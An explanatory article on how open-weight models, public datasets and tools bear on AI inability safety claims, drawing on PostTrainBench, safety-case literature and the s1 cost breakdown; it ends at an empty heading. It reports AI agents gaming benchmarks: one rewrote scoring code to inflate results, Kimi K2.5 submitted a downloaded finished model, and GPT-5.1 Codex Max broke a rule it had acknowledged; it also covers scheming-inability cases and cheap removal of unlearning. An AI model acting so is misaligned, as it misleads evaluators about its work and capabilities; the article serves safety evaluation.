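# Existing open-weight models, public datasets and tools as free resources in AI capability claims

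## What a capability claim says, and where public resources enter it

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do. Developers make such claims about dangerous tasks in particular, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. An inability claim is a claim that a model cannot do a specified harmful thing within stated resources, even with its restrictions removed. These restrictions are mostly the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that a company puts around it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

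Few people who want to misuse a model would use it alone. They can combine it with data, software and other models from the internet, much of it free. Whether an inability claim is true therefore depends partly on resources that the model's developer did not make and does not control.

### What anyone can download

Public resources are open-weight models, datasets, code and tools that anyone can obtain without the developer's permission.

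An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish the two because most of these releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the model. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, because it cannot recall the copies.

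Datasets are collections of text, images, measurements or worked examples, such as a database of protein sequences or a set of solved hacking exercises. Code libraries are ready-made software for common jobs such as training a neural network or simulating a molecule. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which can improve it at one kind of task or remove its refusals. Agent tools, also called scaffolding, are programs that connect a model to a web browser, a command line or a memory so it can work through a long task with little help.

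### How the argument for inability runs

Inability claims usually form part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how developers of advanced AI could use the format and introduced the inability argument in its current form. They compare the AI system to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. Inability is like that of an infant who cannot yet walk and so will not take the diamond in any setting, whereas a robber in jail is stopped only by the jail.

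Their argument has six parts:

1. A red team, a group whose job is to think like attackers, identifies strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing. A system that fails them should also be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for instance on demonstrations by humans.
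4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period in which it operates, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is competitive with users and with the AI system at finding harmful strategies.

In one illustration, the harm is a terrorist bioweapon, the strategy is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development.

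Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. The argument depends heavily on it because a single success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the worst behavior found in testing as a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise models' performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

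Public resources affect nearly every part of this argument. Which strategies are realistic depends on what an attacker already has, which may include fine-tuning examples from a public dataset and scaffolding from a public code repository. The forecast that the model will keep failing is partly a forecast of what other people will publish. Clymer and colleagues noted this problem for scaffolding, since a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task and better versions keep appearing. They ask developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous ability, which developers can check with easier versions of the task. As an alternative, they suggest monitoring improvements in scaffolding and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the weights are secure.

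Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) quantify the margin in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their sample safety case includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training with over 10% of the computing power used in the model's original training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. This buffer is a single allowance for whatever outsiders may do, and does not specify which datasets, models and libraries they have on the first day.

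*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a more recent example of this argument, Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm requires both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. It then used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires top-level human stealth, and they cited accidents, which can cause severe harm without any stealth, as counter-examples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

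They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model together with scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, because DeepMind's paper did not specify. They could not find how long the claim was supposed to hold, and they wanted the developer to describe what observations would mean it no longer held. A claim missing these details can be true on one reading and false on another.

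### Who makes these claims, and what rests on them

The developer normally writes the safety case. As Buhl and colleagues describe the process, an internal or outside reviewer then checks it, and it goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. The decision may be whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system. Goemans and colleagues want a more future-proof analysis when weights are published, because the developer cannot effectively take the model offline afterwards.

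Practice is looser than this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Some companies' risk claims do get outside review. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which assesses how far the company's systems pose catastrophic risk, argues in one part that the risk from its models automating research and development is very low. The evaluation organization METR (2026), in its original review of that part, did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion.

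Failing to establish an inability claim also has consequences. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. They rated the inability argument as potentially strong for weak systems but poor at scaling to powerful ones, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

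### The claim as a formula

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and they hold that claims about AI systems have to be conditional on their context. For an inability claim, the conditions fit into one sentence: no procedure that starts from model *M* and public resources *S*, as they stood on date *t*, and spends at most budget *B*, achieves task *X*. In symbols:

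$$\neg\,\exists\, p \in P(M, S_t) \;\text{ such that }\; \mathrm{cost}(p) \le B \;\text{ and }\; p \text{ achieves } X$$

Here *P*(*M*, *S*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the set of all procedures that someone could run from that starting point, including prompts, fine-tuning runs, agent set-ups and any mixture of them. The task *X* needs a standard of success, for example that the procedure works in at least half of all attempts. The cost of a procedure covers hardware, skill, time and money. Items in *S* are free to obtain, but using them may still take a good deal of these resources, which counts against *B*. A procedure can also use items outside *S*, but the cost of buying or building them counts against *B* too.

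*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives a reason to keep *S* separate from the budget. It describes an AI system by what it spends, how it spends it and what information it may use, and it points out that an answer key changes what information the system may use even when consulting it uses little of the budget. A public dataset can have the same effect, since the file takes seconds to copy but may contain the results of years of laboratory work.

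The budget is hard to set for a different reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* ties elicitation to the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no definite stopping point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that links elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. The assessors scored the framework 75% on this point and wanted more detail on what those resources were.

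Some definitions of capability do not include *S* or *t*. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present in a model if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a set level and survives small changes of wording. A capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. These definitions are sensible for studying a model's internals, but showing that a capability is absent does not prove an inability claim. If *S* contains the right training data and *B* covers the training run, then a procedure exists and the claim is false.

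Adding an item to *S* or raising *B* can only add procedures that fit within the budget, so it can make a true inability claim false but never the reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, and people rarely delete every copy of a useful dataset. *S*<sub>*t*</sub> therefore mostly grows over time, and an inability claim can become false without any change to the model.

As a harmless example, suppose a language model finished training in the spring, and the task is to name the first Sunday train from a small town under the winter timetable. The person asking has ten minutes. The railway puts the new timetable online as a free file on 1 November. Whether it is true that the model cannot do the task depends on *S* and *t*.

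- If *S* is empty, it is true. The model has never seen the times, and gathering them by telephone would take longer than ten minutes.
- If *S* includes the railway's public files and *t* is 1 December, it is false, because the person can paste the file into the prompt.
- If *S* includes the same files and *t* is 1 October, it is true again, because the winter timetable is not yet among them.

The model is the same in all three cases. "The model cannot do it" is neither true nor false until the speaker states *S* and *t*.

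### Marginal risk and the baseline

The formula also covers procedures that don't use *M*. If *S* contains an open-weight model that can already achieve *X*, the inability claim about *M* is false even though *M* contributed nothing. Many assessments therefore compare the model with a baseline, which is the set of resources people are assumed to have without it. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that baseline, and uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with the model compared with the baseline. The baseline date is the date on which the assessor freezes these resources. A fixed baseline uses the same date for every model, such as 2021, while a rolling baseline includes whatever is available when each new model is assessed. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline without specifying how safe the comparison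 system is known to be.

### Three answers about what is free

Someone writing an inability claim can answer the question about *S* in three ways. They can treat nothing as free, so that everything beyond the model itself counts against the budget. They can treat a named list of resources as free and count everything else. Or they can treat everything public as free, including resources they don't know about.

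Suppose, for example, that the cheapest way to achieve *X* with a certain model requires a dataset that would cost $50,000 to assemble, agent software that would cost $20,000 to write, and $4,000 of computing time. The dataset and the software are both public, and the budget is $30,000.

| What the claim treats as free | Cost that counts against the budget | Is the inability claim true? |
|---|---|---|
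| Nothing | $74,000 | Yes |
| A named list with only the software on it | $54,000 | Yes |
| A named list with only the dataset on it | $24,000 | No |
| Everything public | $4,000 | No |

The two middle rows differ only in which item the writer put on the list, and that is enough to reverse the verdict.

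## Deciding which public resources the claim treats as free

Which of the three answers is right depends on what the claim is about. A claim about the harm a person could do with a model should treat nearly every public resource as free, because that person can use all of them. A claim about the model's own skill needs a test that excludes resources that would do the task in the model's place. A developer who uses a skill test to support a claim about harm can badly misjudge that harm.

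### PostTrainBench and its rules

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents train other AI models, is a good example because its rules allow some public resources and forbid others. A newly trained language model, called a base model, mostly continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers of open-weight models often publish both versions. The benchmark gave each agent a small base model, one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip), ten hours and unrestricted internet access. The agent had to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, science questions, coding, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice. The benchmark pairs four base models with the seven tests, for 28 combinations.

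The agents got no starter code or training data, but they could use almost anything they found online. They could not train on the test questions or answers, alter the scoring program, or fine-tune any model except the one provided. In particular, they could not submit the finished assistant that the base model's developer had published. A second AI system checked the code from each run for violations, and a run that broke the rules got the untouched base model's score.

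### The case for counting everything

People who misuse a model start from what is online, and so did the agents in PostTrainBench. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding of Google's Gemma 3 4B. It searched the web for a public set of coding exercises, wrote a training program and loaded 203,178 examples, which was too many for the time it had. It tried again with fewer and, after a little over nine hours, had raised the score from 0 to 37.3%. The agent's fees were $4.62, and the chip cost up to $30. If an inability claim rested on a test where the agent had to write those exercises itself, it would describe a situation that no user is in.

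The cost of making a public resource is also sunk. If someone spent $50,000 compiling a public dataset, an attacker can download it without paying any of that sum. A claim that includes the $50,000 in the attacker's costs overstates what the attacker will spend.

Human experts are judged the same way. Nobody calls a programmer incompetent for importing a library, or a chemist for looking up a boiling point, and a comparison between a model and an expert is lopsided if only the expert may use reference works. But schools also set closed-book exams when they want to know what a student has learned. The analogy therefore supports treating public resources as free when the question is what someone can get done, but much less strongly when the question is how good the model is.

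These arguments make it hard to defend a rule that no public resource counts as free. Taken literally, that rule would exclude PostTrainBench itself, because the base models and training software it uses are public resources that other people made.

### The case against

Treating every public resource as free can credit a model with abilities that belong to something it downloaded. In one PostTrainBench run, the model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, so it submitted the finished assistant version instead. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished version averages 49.4% across the seven tests and the base version 6.7%. A score of 49.4% would not measure Kimi's skill at training models, because any agent that can run a download command could match it, and the test would no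 longer separate strong agents from weak ones.

This is a good reason to rate Kimi low on engineering, but not to doubt that someone using Kimi could get a good small model, since Kimi did obtain one.

If testers count everything public as free, their results from different dates also stop being comparable. Gao and colleagues raised the PostTrainBench score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 13.1% to 30.0% by fine-tuning it on records of 324 sessions in which frontier AI systems had trained other models. Once such records are public, these testers will report a much higher ability for the same original weights than they did a month earlier, and a reader could mistake a new dataset for a better model. Stating the date beside each result mostly solves this.

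Responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose that company A's model and company B's open-weight model each succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time, but succeed 60% of the time when used together. Each company has claimed that its model cannot reach 50%. Both claims are true if no public resources are treated as free, but if all of them are, both claims are false and each company can blame the other. Company A's claim then became false on the day company B released its weights, even though company A may have changed nothing since publishing it.

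But Company A's claim can be false even if the company is not to blame, and whoever decides whether its model stays on the market still needs to know whether the claim is true.

A more practical difficulty is that however many combinations testers try, most of the internet's datasets and programs will remain untried. The main attraction of a named list is that it limits what they have to test.

### Named lists and what they leave out

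If a claim lists the public resources it treats as free, a reviewer can install the same software, load the same data and repeat the test. The result may still depend heavily on what the list contains. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own agent program, and 7.7% when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The untouched base models averaged 7.5%. With only OpenCode on the list, a developer could have reported that this model can barely improve a base model, which the Codex CLI result contradicts.

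A list can't cover what its author didn't anticipate. In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent rewrote part of the scoring software to inflate its results, and another downloaded a finished assistant. Rank and colleagues then revised the instructions and added the AI judge. The agents also had a key to OpenAI's paid models because some of the tests need those models for grading, so the team had to forbid the agents from using the key to generate training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this ban about two and a half hours into one run and broke it at around hour seven.

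Gao and colleagues point out that the rules still do not prohibit distillation, in which an agent runs a larger open-weight model on its own machine and trains the small model on the answers. They note that this may be a fairly simple way to raise scores. In their own runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of the 28 combinations, GLM-5.2 in two, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none. The original rules were also not quite consistent about using other models. The agents' instructions forbade downloading the finished version of their base model, while the judge's instructions allowed downloading other models to run or test them.

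Failing to forbid a resource in a benchmark makes the scores too high. Leaving a resource out of an inability claim is more dangerous, because it makes the claim too reassuring.

For a claim about harm, listing the public resources that don't count as free is safer than listing the ones that do. Such a claim treats every public resource as free except for a few named exclusions, gives a reason for each exclusion, and includes a record of what the testers tried. A dataset that nobody thought of then counts as free by default, and a reviewer who knows about it can see from the record that the testers never used it. PostTrainBench already comes close to this, since its agents may use any data and any training method that the rules do not forbid.

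### The score under each rule

PostTrainBench reports a weighted average over the seven tests. The weight of test *i* is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores are those of the official finished models and the untouched base models. Tests on which official post-training achieves less therefore count for more, and competition mathematics has about three times the weight of function calling. The March 2026 results fit the possible rules as follows.

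| What counts as free | What someone does with it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base model | Runs it unchanged | 7.5% |
| The base model and a few worked examples | Puts the examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Public data and software, but no finished model | Has the best agent train the base model for up to ten hours | 23.2% |
| Everything public | Downloads the finished model | 51.1% |

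The version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine learning conference ICML puts the best agent at 27.9% and the official models at the same 51.1%.

The bottom row is a minimum, because someone free to use everything would take whichever model was better for the job, and agents sometimes beat the official models on a single test. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's finished version.

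The agent's contribution also depends on the baseline. The best agent scored 23.2, which is 15.7 points above the untouched base models (7.5) and 5.1 above the same models with a few examples in the prompt (18.1). With the ICML figure of 27.9, the gains are 20.4 and 9.8 points.

The difference is so large because untouched base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. On the science test they averaged 8.5%, while random guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach roughly 30% on the benchmark just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Beating an untouched base model is therefore easy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an analysis of 1,338 attempts by AI agents to post-train a model, found that frontier agents improved on the base model on all seven tests.

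The 5.1 points come entirely from function calling. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 75.9% on that test, while the prompted base models averaged 1.7%. At the benchmark's weights, that gap is worth about 5.5 points. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of training by the agent produced a score about half a point lower than prompting the base models with a few examples.

Even this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the agent's skill, because the prompted test also dropped the chat template, the fixed conversation format that the standard test applies to every model. In school mathematics, the base models averaged 20.4% on the standard test and 45.0% on the prompted test, even though the standard test already includes ten worked examples. The template probably explains a good part of that gap. A trained model also has the practical advantage of working without examples.

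### Scores since March

Agents have since come much closer to the official models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents with a searchable library of more than 300 published papers on training methods. Using GLM-5.2, the group scored 39.0% on the seven-test version, while the same model in an ordinary agent program scored 31.7%. In a separate comparison on one base model, removing the planning step that draws on the papers cut the score from 37.8% to 32.5%. Published research is also a public resource, and a list that names the free resources could easily omit it.

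Version 1.2 of the benchmark drops function calling and keeps the other six tests. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the version 1.2 results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, using leaderboard data from 5 November 2026. The best listed agent, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 53.7%.

Raw scores from the two versions are not comparable, but the trend is roughly visible in how much of the gap between base and official models the agent closed.

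| Test version | Base | Best agent | Official | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, four base models, seven tests | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |
| *TrainExplorer*, four base models, seven tests | 7.5% | 39.0% | 51.1% | 72% |
| Version 1.2, Qwen3-4B only, six tests | 15.5% | 53.7% | 61.2% | 83% |

Fable 5.1 beat the official version of Qwen3-4B in creative writing, health advice and coding. It remained far behind in competition mathematics, at 25.3% against 53.3%. Someone with both models who used the better one for each test would average about 62.6%, slightly more than with the official model alone.

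The choice of rule therefore matters less on this benchmark than it did in March, when downloading the finished model beat the best agent by 28 points. The difference in the newest results is under 8 points. It is still large for weaker agents. GLM-5.3 scored 36.6% on the same test, while a person using it could have gotten 61.2% by downloading the finished model instead.

### Where other benchmarks draw the line

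Other benchmarks of AI research skill restrict different resources. In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, an agent has to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing the code itself. It may search the web, but the original authors' code is off limits. MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Agents may not look at the solutions that many entrants post online afterwards.

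Each task in METR's RE-Bench gives the agent a working but mediocre solution to improve. Returning that solution unchanged scores 0, and matching an expert's reference solution scores 1. The agent is free to use the starting code, but the scoring subtracts its value, so the agent gets no credit for what it was given.

*MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, sound and video, takes a similar approach. On its understanding tasks, agents start from Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which its developer has already post-trained, and the results include the change from that model's score. PostTrainBench's rules forbid agents from starting with such a model.

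Benchmarks also differ in whether agents have to find the free resources themselves. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes PostTrainBench Lite, a shorter version of PostTrainBench in which agents receive a ready-made store of public datasets as well as internet access. Gao and colleagues went further for models that could not use their web search tool, and downloaded in advance the resources that other agents had used in published records of their runs. This is reasonable for a claim about harm, because an attacker can read those records too, but it makes a test of skill easier, since Gao and colleagues describe the choice of dataset as crucial to the result.

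### When a benchmark's rule suits a safety claim

The rule against finished models isolates the agent's skill, so the score understates what a determined person could obtain. In March 2026 the best PostTrainBench score was 23.2%, but anyone could download small models that averaged 51.1% on these seven tests. If a developer had claimed then that nobody with its agent, one H100 and ten hours could obtain a small model that averages 40%, the claim would have been false.

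A developer can check whether a rule suits a claim by asking if the forbidden item has a counterpart in the real task. For some claims it has none. OpenAI uses PostTrainBench Lite to assess whether its models could help to improve AI systems, including their own successors. A company at the frontier cannot download a finished version of a model that does not exist yet, so it makes sense to deny the agent one in the test. The score for each combination is

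$$\mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{s_{\text{trial}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{instruct}} - s_{\text{base}}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

where "clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The official finished model would score exactly 1, so an agent that could simply submit it would get full marks for no research at all. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was better than GPT-5.5 at selecting data and running experiments but did not yet reliably design complete training recipes. That is a conclusion about skill, and the test suits it.

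The same question applies to distillation. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so an agent that gets its score by copying a larger teacher has not shown that it could advance the frontier. A small company or a lone attacker can use a stronger model as a teacher, so a test of a claim about either should allow distillation.

Whether PaperBench's rule is appropriate for a safety claim depends on whether the code is public. If the code for a dangerous method is public, an agent's failure to rewrite it from the paper is poor evidence of safety, because an attacker would just download it. If the code is not public, the attacker faces the same task as the agent, and the rule is appropriate.

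Claims about misuse usually call for fewer prohibitions than a benchmark imposes, but testers should still keep the test's answers off limits, even when those answers are public. A model that has memorized the answers to a proxy task is no better at the dangerous task. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from the coding test. This made the score less informative, but it gave the agent nothing that would help with a different coding job. A finished model differs from memorized answers because its abilities remain useful outside the test.

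A benchmark can also give agents resources that the real task lacks. PostTrainBench agents could run the scoring program as often as they liked, and Opus 4.6 used it to find individual function-calling questions that the model it was training got wrong, then wrote training data for them. Someone trying to build a weapon has no program that grades each attempt within minutes. When the real task lacks such feedback, a high benchmark score may overstate what the agent could do.

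## Counting what it still costs to use a free resource

Public resources are free to copy, but the cost of using them still counts against a claim's budget. Running one of the largest open-weight models privately can take close to a million dollars' worth of chips, while fine-tuning a smaller one on a ready-made dataset can cost under $20.

### Finding the resource and knowing what it can do

A famous model takes almost no effort to find. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, has a page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* that includes commands for downloading and starting the model.

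Finding out what an open model can do takes work, because published scores can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Someone who chooses a model by its scores may have to test several before finding one that works for their task.

Other people's experiments can remove much of the cost of finding out whether a free resource works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model and the fixes were both free. Before the test, an attacker would have had to risk money to find out whether the combination worked. Now the attacker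 knows that it can, but still has to pay for the attempt.

### Hardware

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes of memory at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they still take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the 32 gigabytes on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

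An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model needs at least 18. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so the model would need three machines, or 24 chips. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, advertises an H100 at $2.00 an hour, so 24 would cost $48 an hour. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the purchase price at roughly $40,000 per chip, or about $960,000 for all 24.

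Newer chips have more memory. The chipmaker AMD describes how to run the earlier Kimi K3, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters, on one machine with eight chips of 288 gibibytes each. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use and has not published a minimum. A business serves many customers at once, but an attacker may need only one running copy, so a developer who used the production figure to estimate the chips needed for misuse could overstate the number by a factor of eight.

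People can also save money by accepting slower answers. Kimi K3 consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them at each step, so *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of used servers instead of buying a cluster for more than $100,000. That may suit someone who has a few questions and can wait, but it is much less practical for an agent that has to write millions of words.

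Paying a hosting company for each answer is usually the cheapest way to use an open-weight model. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens (word fragments) for Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, in April 2026. But a host can see the requests, refuse them and close the account, and it may not let customers change the weights. A claim about what people could do with a modified model should therefore use the cost of running a private copy.

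Smaller models need far less. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be somewhat longer because of the benchmark problem. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, will fit on one such card in roughly 18 months, which also suggests a longer lag. With no limit on size, open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A new ability may therefore reach people who can rent a rack of chips well before it reaches people with a gaming computer.

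Each of these prices should be given with its date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about five- to tenfold per year.

### Skill, data, time and license terms

Zhang sorts attackers into five levels of technical skill. People at the lowest level only type prompts into existing products. Those at the second can run their own copy of a model, those at the third can build automated systems around it, and those at the fourth can change its weights. AI agents now do some of this work, but not all of them managed it in PostTrainBench, so people making capability claims can't assume that skill is free for everyone.

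How much data someone has to prepare depends on what the model can already do. Restoring a capability that a developer tried to remove can take very little data. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Teaching a model to do something new generally takes more examples, and for a specialized task an expert may have to write or check them.

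Time is a separate limit because some attackers don't have much of it. Zhang cites a study of American terrorism that had usable dates for 272 cases. Planning took ten days or less in one in five of these cases, and it ended within three years in almost all of them. Attackers who plan for ten days or less can't complete a three-month project unless they can pay other people to speed it up.

License terms matter mainly to people who intend to obey them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license, which a company would have to read before building a product on the model, but which someone planning a crime will ignore. License terms can therefore usually be left out of a claim about misuse, but not out of a claim about what a law-abiding competitor could do.

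### The reasoning model that cost under $50

In early 2025, several news outlets reported that researchers had spent less than $50 to build a rival to OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The figure is accurate for one step of the project but leaves out the rest of the work.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate the reasoning and answer for each. Removing defective items left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models solved, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring questions with long reasoning.

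Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early when answering a question, the software blocks the stop and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

| Test | Starting model | s1 | OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition | 26.7% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| 500 other competition mathematics problems | 84.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
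| PhD-level science questions | 49.0% | 59.6% | 73.3% |

The computing cost is easy to check:

$$16 \text{ chips} \times \frac{26}{60} \text{ hours} \approx 7 \text{ H100-hours}, \qquad 7 \times \$2 = \$14$$

Muennighoff told the news site TechCrunch that he could rent the computing power for about $20 (Bailey, 2025, *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*). "Under $50" is therefore right for the final training run.

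The starting model cost far more. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the size of the Qwen2.5 training data as 18 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (32.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training, so the run would take roughly 2.4 million H100-hours, or about $5 million at $2 an hour. That is about 350,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning. The cost estimate is rough because Alibaba may have used other chips at other prices. It also leaves out staff, failed runs and the later training that turned the base model into an assistant.

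Replacing the model today would cost less than $5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the cost by a factor of 36, to around $140,000. Epoch AI derived the rate from frontier models, so it may not hold for a model of this size.

The $14 also omits most of the s1 project itself. Google's model had to answer 59,000 questions, other models had to attempt and grade them, and the researchers had to design the process. One comparison run, on all 59,000 examples, took 394 H100-hours, or nearly $800. The selection work also mattered. Without the "Wait" trick, a version trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples scored 36.7% on the 30 competition problems, against 50.0% for the version trained on the selected examples. The gap is only four problems, but the random version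 also did worse on the other two tests.

Muennighoff and colleagues then published the examples, the code and the finished model, so anyone who wants s1 today can download it without repeating any of this work or spending the $14. GMI Cloud considers a single H100 enough to run Qwen3-32B, a similar model.

| Question | Answer in dollars | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| What did the main training run of the starting model cost? | About $5 million | "Cheap reasoning model builds on millions of dollars of earlier computing" |
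| What would it cost to train an equal starting model now? | Perhaps $140,000 | "Yesterday's models are getting much cheaper to rebuild" |
| What did the final fine-tuning run cost? | $14 to $20 | "Researchers turn a free model into a reasoning model for under $50 of computing" |
| What did the whole s1 project cost? | Unknown, but well above $800 | None about a total under $50 |
| What does it cost to use s1 today? | About $2 an hour | "Anyone with some technical skill can run this model for a few dollars" |

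Some of the original headlines went further. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) applied the price to developing the whole model. It also claimed a general win over o1-preview, although s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but clearly lost in science. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* applied the price only to computing. It noted that copying existing models from their outputs is cheap, while training new ones that push the boundaries is probably still expensive.

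Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already learned to reason from its original training data and that their 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. If so, an evaluator who tests an open-weight model as released can miss an ability that someone else could bring out for about $14, though the result does not show that $14 can add any ability to any model.

The license terms were also a constraint, at least formally. The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* pointed out that Google's terms forbid customers from using Gemini to develop competing models. A company repeating the data collection would have to take that restriction seriously.

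### Whose cost the claim means

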